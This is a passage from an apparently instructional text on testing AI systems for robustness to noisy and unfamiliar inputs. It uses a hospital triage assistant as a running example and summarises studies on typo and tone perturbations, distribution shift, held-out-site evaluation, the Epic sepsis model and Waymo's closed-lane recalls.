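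Irrelevant material ranges from harmless padding to text that points to a wrong answer. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) added three kinds of misleading text to classification questions: a false claim about the answer, a question suggesting another answer, and a misleading sentence inside the item itself. Models changed their answers most on questions they were already more likely to get wrong. A patient describing symptoms might add similar text, such as "my brother-in-law says it's heartburn."

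### Comparing a case with itself

A paired test compares the system's answers to two versions of the same case. It takes five steps:

1. Run the system on clean cases with known answers.
2. Run it on the same clean cases again, to see how often its answers change for no reason.
3. Make versions of each case with one defect at several levels of severity.
4. Have a person who has not seen the original give the right answer for each version.
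5. Run the system on the altered versions and count the cases that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Step 1 also turns up faulty cases. Before testing voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) gave each task in writing to three frontier models. It then checked every task that any model failed completely, and corrected or removed the task if it was at fault.

Skipping step 2 can make noise look more harmful than it is. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice questions with typing errors and speech-like rewording. Running the clean questions a second time flipped 7.5% of the answers, even with settings meant to prevent random variation.

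The severity levels in step 3 come from image recognition. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each. Testing at several levels matters because damage is often not proportional to the amount of noise. When Hu and colleagues put typing errors into a growing share of words, accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words had errors, then fell. With an error in every word, it dropped by 30 to 40 percentage points on a set of arithmetic problems. A tester who tried only light typing errors would have called these models robust. The clustering of errors also matters, since three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%.

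Hu and colleagues also show why step 4 is necessary. Some dictation tools use a language model to shorten what the speaker said. When they imitated this shortening, accuracy fell by 24% relative to the clean questions, but by only 15% on the questions whose meaning a language model judged to be unchanged. Much of the drop seems to have come from rewrites that changed the question. For medical messages, a doctor should judge whether the meaning has changed.

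The arithmetic in step 5 is short. If b cases break, f cases get fixed and the test has n cases, accuracy changes by (f − b)/n, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(b + f − (b − f)²/n) / n

Suppose the assistant gets 270 of 300 clean messages right. Adding typing errors to the same messages turns 20 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, leaving 258 right. Accuracy has fallen by 4 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. If the hospital had used 300 clean messages and 300 different messy ones, the margin for the same drop would be 5.2 points, and the drop could have been chance. The two counts are also worth reporting separately. If 30 right answers become wrong and 30 wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same, but 60 patients get different advice because of their typing.

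A hospital choosing between models should run the paired test on each one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at sorting users' requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, which fell by 1.3. The ratio is imprecise, because the test used one random set of errors on 500 requests and 1.3 points is six or seven requests, but the gap of about ten points between the two drops is too large to ignore.

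### A blur that hides the lesion

It can be hard to tell whether a defect is only noise or has changed the right answer. Suppose a patient sends a photo of a dark mole with a ragged edge, and the doctors agree that someone should examine it within weeks. The tester then makes five increasingly blurred versions of the photo. In the second, the edge is soft but still visibly ragged. In the fourth, the mole is a brown smudge, and a doctor who sees only this version says they can't tell and asks for another photo.

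The test measures what the system should do with the photo it receives, even though the patient still has the same mole and still needs the same appointment. The blur is noise at level two, but by level four it has removed the evidence, and the right answer becomes "cannot tell." If the tester keeps the original label at level four, an assistant that asks for a better photo is marked wrong and one that guesses is marked right.

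This is why the person in step 4 must not have seen the original. Someone who knows where the ragged edge was will probably still see it in the smudge. The tester should then score the readable and unreadable versions separately. The assistant should give the original advice on readable versions, and ask for a new photo or pass the case to a nurse on unreadable ones. The original label is still useful for judging how much harm a wrong guess would do.

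The same check works for text. If a later letter clearly replaces an old medication list, the contradiction between them is noise, because a careful reader can resolve it. If neither document has a date and the drug affects the advice, the assistant should ask the patient.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

When a system rejects images it cannot grade, this has drawbacks that a test on good images won't reveal. Google built a system to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and to reject images too poor to grade. In earlier tests, its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months.

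The cause was mostly ordinary working conditions. A good retinal photograph needs a dark room so that the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected an image with a little blur or a dark corner even though they could see the retina well enough. A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work.

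Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and a rejection isn't an accuracy error in the usual sense. But accuracy figures alone give a misleading picture of a screening program that can't process a fifth of its images. Testers should count every rejected input and check how many a specialist could have read. Here that would have meant taking photographs in the clinics, with the nurses, cameras and lighting the program would use.

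### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

The study that most closely matches the triage assistant is *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's history written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each question, changing the patient's gender, the tone or the formatting, and gave these versions to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Another copy of Llama 3 recorded whether the advice in each reply was to manage at home, visit a clinician or get further resources such as a test.

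The models answered each version three times. The team then subtracted the changes that occurred between repeated answers to the original message, so the numbers below show only the additional effect, in percentage points, on the advice to manage at home:

| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
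| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Extra spaces and missing capitals caused more of the dangerous mistakes than typos did. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. In a separate experiment with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% on average.

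The study has weaknesses. A small language model both wrote the changes in tone and gender and read the replies. Clinicians' answers were available for only 60% to 80% of the messages, and all four models tested are now old. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that advice changes when it should not, and do not expect a given alteration always to shift the advice in the same direction.

Whether tone counts as noise is also debatable, since a doctor might reasonably take dramatic language as a sign of severe pain. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) makes this testable by collecting triage decisions from both clinicians and models on the same altered cases. If clinicians change their decisions too, the alteration carries information. In *Green Shielding* (2026), adding an anxious, urgent sentence to medical questions or rewriting them in the first person had meaningful effects, though smaller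 ones than changing the questions' content or format.

### A remark that plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose four-level scale the triage assistant uses, tested how context affects ChatGPT Health's responses. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they collected 960 responses to 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message played down the symptoms. Three doctors had independently set the right level of urgency.

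*ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, from epocrates, reports that playing down the symptoms shifted ChatGPT's advice toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That would raise a 5% chance of such a shift to 38%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

News coverage reported a different result, that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This error rate covers all versions and depends on the format of the test as well as on the system. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the prompts instructed the system to answer with a single letter from A to D and not to ask questions. They could not access ChatGPT Health, so they tested five other models. On one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency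 care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

These 25 runs all used the same case, and their results are the opposite of those in *AcuityBench*, which found under-triage more common in conversation. The format clearly affects the results, but nobody can predict in which direction, so the hospital has to test in the format it will use.

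The evidence for the effect of the remark is stronger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two strong models from the same period all 16 original versions of each of two emergencies, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, so the remark did not change its recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the message played down the symptoms.

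### Noisy phone calls

Many patients would rather phone than type. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks in which a simulated caller asks to return a product, change a flight or fix a phone plan. An agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% on clean calls and 26% to 38% on realistic, noisy ones.

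On the 114 retail tasks, the team added one difficulty at a time:

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With background noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents hardly affected Google's agent but lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points. An accent is closer to unfamiliar input than to noise, but a hospital with patients from many countries needs to know about such a gap. Testers also can't predict the combined effect of several difficulties by adding up their separate effects. xAI's agent lost fewer points with all three difficulties together than with accents alone, though some of that difference may be chance because the test had only 114 tasks.

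Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 14 of the failures to mistakes by the simulated caller. In the other calls, the agents often failed at the start because they could not get a name or email address right, even when the caller spelled it out.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra, the company that led the work, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Phonic 1 now leads Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with 79.9%, not far below the best text models in Sierra's April comparison. The leaderboard lists one τ-Voice score for each model and no clean-audio score, so buyers still can't tell how much noise lowers a given agent's score.

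Typing errors are probably a smaller problem for current models than for the models in the older studies. When Hu and colleagues let models reason at length before answering, almost all the damage from typing errors disappeared, but the damage from conversational speech remained.

### Thousands of scattered files

When an agent does office work, the relevant facts are spread over many documents, some of which are outdated or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) describes a test built around this problem. Its 91 tasks, such as writing a financial model or a board presentation, are set in four simulated projects. The nearly 2,000 source files include exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

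Graders check each result against pass-or-fail criteria. At launch, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Scattered information is a likely cause, but the criteria that need more files may also be harder in other ways. Giving the agent the same task twice, once with the full archive and once with only the files it needs, would help test this explanation.

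Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1653. These Elo ratings compare models with one another and combine correctness with the quality of analysis and presentation. They show clear progress since the summer, but they don't show the share of tasks an agent now gets entirely right, which matters more than rank to a buyer who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it.

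### Does artificial noise predict real noise?

Artificial noise is easy to produce, comes in exact doses and leaves the tester with a clean original. But a system that copes with it may still fail on noise that occurs naturally. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image models and found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, however, found that methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blurry photographs.

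The two findings are compatible because the natural changes in the first study were mainly new collections of photographs and frames from videos, which differ from the training images in much more than blur. Testing a system on artificially blurred images gives reasonable evidence of how it will handle real blur, but poor evidence of how it will perform in a new hospital with different patients and cameras.

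Exact realism seems to matter little for typing errors. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 3.1 points when they replaced letters with ones from neighboring keys, as people do by mistake, and by 3.6 points when they replaced letters at random. A tester can also check artificial errors against a record of real ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 729,755 errors from Korean keyboard and voice input, and its five artificial types covered 96.2% of them. The test also needs to use these types in the right proportions.

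Combined errors are a bigger gap in testing. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French texts at two intensities and found that all six models became less accurate, and their confidence less reliable, as intensity rose. But it applied each kind of alteration separately, whereas a hurried patient may mistype, skip punctuation and leave out a word in the same sentence. Real inputs also produce failures that a tester might not think to look for. In *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on real conversations in more than 60 languages, models such as GPT Realtime 1.5 often misunderstood short, noisy requests and replied in the wrong language.

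A hospital can get many of the benefits of both natural and artificial noise by cleaning up real messages. It takes 200 messy messages from its own inbox and has someone write a clean copy of each, correcting the spelling and removing digressions without adding any facts. Each version is then labelled by a doctor who has not seen the other. This gives the hospital a paired test with natural noise. If the assistant loses about as much accuracy here as on artificial noise of similar severity, the hospital has some reason to use artificial noise for larger tests. If it loses much more, the artificial noise is missing something, and the hospital can look for it in the messages the assistant got wrong only in their messy version.

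## Inputs unlike the training data

A clean message can still be of a kind that was rare or absent in the triage assistant's training data, like the chest-pain message in regional dialect. The tester has to work out which kinds of message the training data or earlier tests left out, then test how the assistant handles them.

### What can change between test and service

Let x stand for a message and y for the right advice. There are three kinds of distribution shift, which differ in what changes.

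Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of message arrives, P(x), while the right advice for any given message stays the same. For instance, a new clinic beside a university will bring in more messages about sports injuries.

Label shift is a change in P(y), how often each answer is correct. In flu season, more patients need a visit within 48 hours, but their messages read much like those of patients who needed one in June.

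Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the right answer to a given input. Suppose a regulator warns that a common tablet can damage the stomach lining. Before the warning, a patient who wrote "I've had mild stomach pain since I started the new tablets" would have been correctly advised to stay home, but the same message now calls for a visit within 48 hours.

| Shift | What changes | Can the hospital detect it without new labels? |
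|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of messages | Yes, by comparing old and new messages |
| Label | The mix of right answers | Yes, if messages at each level of urgency still read the same |
| Concept | The right answer to the same message | No |

To detect covariate shift, the hospital can train a simple classifier to tell last year's messages from this month's. If the classifier beats chance on messages it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. The change doesn't necessarily make the assistant's advice worse, since the assistant may handle sports injuries well.

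Label shift takes a little algebra. Suppose that in testing the assistant flagged 90% of emergencies, and 5% of all other messages, as emergencies. If emergencies make up a share π of the traffic, the assistant will flag

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

of all messages. With π at 5%, that is 9.25%. If the flagged share rises to 13.5%, solving for π gives 10%, so emergencies have doubled, and the hospital has learned this without asking a doctor to read anything. It can then reweight its old test results to the new mix. But the flagged share would also reach 13.5% if emergencies had stayed at 5% and the false alarm rate had risen from 5% to about 9.5%. To rule that out, doctors have to label a sample of the new messages.

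With concept shift, the messages may look exactly as they did before, so neither check will detect it. The hospital needs new labels at regular intervals and someone who follows changes in medical guidelines.

Moving a system to a new hospital usually brings all three kinds of shift. Research datasets cover only part of the possible range. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), *NICO++*, a dataset of 200,000 images, came with separate measures of covariate and concept shift, which showed that earlier datasets covered a narrow range.

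### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet

Deciding whether an input is out-of-distribution requires some knowledge of the training data. If a company trained a classifier on 50,000 X-rays, someone can look at them. But a hospital using a language model trained on much of the internet can't check the training data, and even the developer might struggle to say how much text in a given dialect it included.

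Smaller models can have a similar problem. Image classifiers often start from weights that someone else trained on a larger set of images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of an "unseen" test domain does not explicitly address such weights. A classifier tested on supposedly unseen sketches may already have been trained on many sketches.

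A tester can fall back on substitutes that are possible to check:

- **Newer data:** messages that patients wrote after the model's training data ends.
- **Private data:** messages that have never left the hospital's own systems.
- **Unseen sites:** messages from a clinic whose data nobody used to choose the model, write its instructions or set its thresholds.
- **Rare combinations:** a pregnant patient who takes a blood thinner and has just returned from a malaria region. Each fact is common enough, but few patients combine them.

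Testing on new and private messages is valuable because the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The messages may still closely resemble its training data, since a message about a cough from December 2026 reads much like one from 2023. Newer data is a harder test where the world has changed, for instance through a new drug or virus. Rare combinations probably differ most from the training data, but the tester has to search for them or make them up, so the results don't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

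### Holding out whole clinics

Developers usually make a test set with a random split. They shuffle all the cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. Every clinic, device and month then appears in both the training and test sets, which hides failures that would appear at a new clinic.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from radiology. A model may learn to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a certain disease. If the data are split randomly into training and test sets, the test images carry the marking too, so the model still scores well. At a hospital that doesn't use the marking, the model could miss the disease. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the answer right.

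For the triage assistant, the hospital with six clinics can hold out a whole clinic at a time:

1. Set aside all messages from one clinic.
2. Use the other five to choose the model, adjust its instructions and set any thresholds.
3. Test the result on the clinic set aside.
4. Start afresh and repeat with each of the other clinics.
5. Report all six scores, next to the score from a random split.

The gap between the random-split score and the held-out scores is an estimate of how much the score would drop at another clinic. The same procedure works for regions and devices, such as the phone app and the website. For time periods, the hospital should tune on the earlier months and test on the later ones, because the deployed assistant will always receive messages written after it was tuned. If a patient uses two clinics, all of that patient's messages should be on the same side of the split.

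Suppose the assistant is tested on 60,000 messages from six clinics and meets the hospital's standard at all six. If the clinics were a random draw from a large pool of similar clinics, the 95% upper bound on the share of clinics where it would fall short is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. More messages from the same six clinics would not lower this bound.

Held-out tests can also check claims about special training methods. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test bed with seven datasets, each spanning several domains such as photographs and sketches. They compared nine training algorithms and found that ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data, did as well as the best of them. Earlier reports of progress had come largely from inconsistent testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that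 a method is incomplete unless it states how to choose among the models it produces, because data used to choose a model no longer counts as unseen. A vendor's claim to use a technique for generalizing to new hospitals is therefore much weaker evidence than a test result from a hospital whose data the vendor held out.

A model trained on large and varied data may still do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In a PLOS Biology perspective article, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a model that identifies animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its developers trained it on over 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

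O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that this is close to inevitable, because distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in so many ways that no test set will contain all the variation found in the field. They want researchers to publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and link to tools that let readers run the model on their own labelled images. Until better benchmarks exist, they write, the only true evaluation for a deployment is a test on data from that deployment.

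That advice is sound, but their evidence is too weak to support their broader claim that most or all current measures of transfer are severely misleading outside highly constrained settings. They picked cases in which transfer went badly, and 36% is the wildlife model's worst result, not its typical one. Many results also suggest that test scores carry over in one useful respect.

### Accuracy on the line

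A model can lose 20 points of accuracy at a new hospital and still be the best one available, so a hospital choosing among models may care more about how they rank than about how accurate each one is. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues (2021) found that across many datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. On a graph with familiar accuracy on one axis and unfamiliar accuracy on the other, the models lie close to a rising line.

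The line appears after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale:

Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and a is the same for all models. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 61%. If a is positive, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data. If this held everywhere, a hospital could pick a model from published scores and use its own data only to measure how far accuracy drops.

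The main objection is that many benchmarks could hardly have produced a different result. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on what they call misspecified benchmarks. The test data in these benchmarks is unfamiliar, but a model can still do well on it by using every correlation in its training data, including spurious ones.

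Their medical example is the collapsed lung. The false cue is the chest tube, which the Trillium hospitals had also allowed for in their challenge set. In a dataset that researchers studied in 2019, chest tubes were common in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A model that relies on the tube will score well at any hospital whose X-rays also come largely from patients already under treatment, but it will fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

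Salaudeen and Koyejo showed mathematically that a well-specified benchmark, one that does test reliance on spurious correlations, will not show accuracy on the line. They then found that many datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite of ten real-world datasets, do show it. They recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and reconsider how they select models.

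This recommendation is arguably circular, since anyone who keeps only the benchmarks without a line will find no lines. Whether a correlation is harmful also depends on where the model is used. If a hospital's X-rays resemble the training data in every way that matters, the line holds there and the hospital can use it. But a line that rises over all patients can still fall for some of them.

Say model A is 90% accurate on familiar X-rays and model B is 80% accurate. A new hospital has 800 X-rays with the familiar cues and 200 without:

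| | 800 with the cues | 200 without | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 74% |

Model A still does better overall, as the line predicts, but it gets 60 more of the 200 patients wrong than model B.

### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing benchmarks. Their algorithm, OODSelect, does not need to know anything about the patients or pictures in advance. It works as follows:

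1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar cases kept out of training.
2. Run every model on the unfamiliar data, and record for each case whether each model got it right.
3. Fix a number of cases, S.
4. Search for the S unfamiliar cases on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy.
5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

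There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in step 4. OODSelect instead gives each case a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

correlation + λ(S − Σs)²

The second term penalizes weights that don't add up to S, and λ sets how heavily. A correlation of 1 means that the models fall exactly on a rising line, and −1 means exactly on a descending one. The team counted the line as reversed when the correlation was −0.3 or below.

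The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from old networks to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. The models had to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, whether a tissue slide shows a tumor, whether an online comment is toxic, or which animal or object is in a picture. The rank correlation in the table uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

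| Unfamiliar data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
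| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Over the whole set of chest X-rays, models that did better at the old hospitals clearly did better at the new one too. But in a subset of 30,000 X-rays, or 42% of the set, both correlations were −0.99, so the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

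The reversal is weaker elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues write that outliers do not drive their results, but at the subset sizes in the table, the rank correlation stays positive for the sketches and for hospital 5, so a few unusual models may be causing the reversal in those two cases.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the team, told MIT EECS that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." Those percentages are the sizes of the largest reversed subsets. A correlation of −0.46 across hundreds of models makes it likely that a high-ranked model will do relatively badly on the subset, but it doesn't make it likely that the best model will come last.

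### Subsets chosen after the fact

A skeptic will reply that a computer searching through 70,000 X-rays for a subset that reverses the line is bound to find one, just as someone who may pick which coin tosses to count can make any coin look biased. Salaudeen and colleagues anticipated this and ran several controls:

- **New models:** they chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and reported results for the remaining 20%.
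- **New types of model:** they repeated the chest X-ray analysis with, for example, one family of networks only in the search and another only in the final check. The strength of the correlations changed, but the conclusion did not.
- **Random subsets:** random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set. For 55,000 random chest X-rays it was 0.84.
- **Hardest cases:** subsets of the cases that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so mislabelled or impossible images can't explain the reversal. With chest X-rays it did fall as low as −0.44, though that is far from −0.99.

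They also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than arbitrary choices would, although the algorithm had picked each one separately.

These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, at least for the X-rays. Many different models trained on the same data evidently share the same weakness. But the controls used new models on the same images, so they don't show that anyone could tell from a new patient's X-ray whether it belongs to the reversed group. The group is hard to describe. The label for "other" pleural conditions appeared on 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to sort patients by. Picking the images that another model rated least like the training data did not find the reversed groups either.

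It is also unclear how far the result applies to general-purpose models. The team tested models trained on images and text together, without further training on the task. The correlation on the selected subsets was positive in all five collections the team reports, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Both hospitals' images may have been unfamiliar to the models, which had no specific training on either set, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the images are public.

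A hospital can act on this without training thousands of models. If it is choosing between two or three, it can compare them within each subgroup it cares about, such as untreated patients or patients at a single clinic, instead of taking the one with the best average performance. This comparison will miss groups nobody thought to define, but it would catch the chest-tube problem.

### Why there can be no guarantee

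All of these tests use data from places the tester can reach. In *Rural Readiness*, published in October, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) conclude that data from well-resourced hospitals cannot guarantee any fixed level of accuracy for a rural population that has supplied no data, unless some assumption links the two.

The argument starts with a case where all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one is very different, so studying more of the observed ones adds nothing. Suppose two triage assistants give the same advice on every message that city patients send, but opposite advice on pesticide exposure, which no city patient mentions. They will tie on every test that uses city messages, even one with ten million of them. In a farming district one will be right and the other wrong, and the city data cannot show which.

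Dwork and colleagues therefore define a weaker promise. Take all the models under consideration and discard any whose error rate exceeds some limit β at any observed hospital. Call the survivors F. The promise for a model f at a new hospital is

error of f ≤ (highest error of any model in F) + ε

where ε is a small allowance. In words, f will do about as well as the worst model that the evidence has failed to rule out. If the observed hospitals are varied enough to eliminate every bad model, this is a strong promise. If they are all alike, some terrible models survive and the promise is empty, as it should be.

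Even this guarantee can require a lot of data. In the worst case, the number of labelled cases needed grows in proportion to the number of observed hospitals multiplied by a measure of how flexible the models are. If a model can exceed the limit at a small share of hospitals, say 1%, and still count as a survivor, the number of cases needed no longer depends on the number of hospitals. But the guarantee is then weaker, because there are more survivors and the worst of them may be worse.

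Dwork and colleagues also prove that a small labelled sample from the new hospital does not reduce the worst-case amount of data needed from the old ones. This result is about training a model. Testing a finished one is much easier, provided the test cases come from the place where it will be used. If the assistant handles 300 randomly chosen messages from the farming district without a failure, the rule of three puts its error rate there below 1% with 95% confidence, however complex the model.

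The alternative is to make an assumption and state it. The 39% bound for the six clinics depends on the assumption that new clinics come from the same pool as the old ones. Such assumptions are often reasonable, since human bodies don't differ much between hospitals, but the test results cannot confirm them.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

The best-known medical case involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells health-record software, developed the model with data from three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

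Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Michigan, the area under the curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors would have needed to examine eight flagged patients to find one who went on to develop sepsis.

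The hospital and the period were both new to the model, but distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. Wong and colleagues used their own definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before its onset. A developer that defines sepsis differently, or counts later scores, can get a higher performance figure from the same model. Whatever the cause, a hospital relying on Epic's figure would have expected the alarm to perform much better than it did for the Michigan patients, and an analysis of local records was enough to reveal this.

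### Waymo and the closed lanes

Failures on unfamiliar inputs can be hard to fix. Waymo describes one case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. In April 2026, six of its driverless cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

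Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 that did so after 1 October. Three of them entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive in order to avoid closures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 and another that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It filed a new recall on 19 November but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

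A lane closure is a small example of concept shift because the right action changes while the lane stays in the same place and looks the same on the car's map. The cones and signs that mark closures come in many arrangements. But unfamiliarity may only partly explain the failures. In its filing, Waymo attributes them to not recognizing the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, so some cars may have recognized the cones and driven between them anyway.

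Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Closures make up a tiny share of the miles, so even if that average is correct, it provides little evidence about how the cars handle them.

The filing describes the June repair but no test of it. Replaying the April and May incidents could only have shown whether the cars now handled those closures. A stronger test would use closures that played no part in developing the repair, for example by developing it on closures in Phoenix and testing it on closures in the Bay Area. The same applies to the triage assistant. Suppose it misses a stroke because a daughter wrote that her mother was "talking funny", and the hospital rewrites the assistant's instructions. Trying the new instructions on that message proves very little. The hospital should try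 them on stroke messages from clinics whose cases nobody looked at while making the change.

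## Why experts disagree and how disagreement is measured

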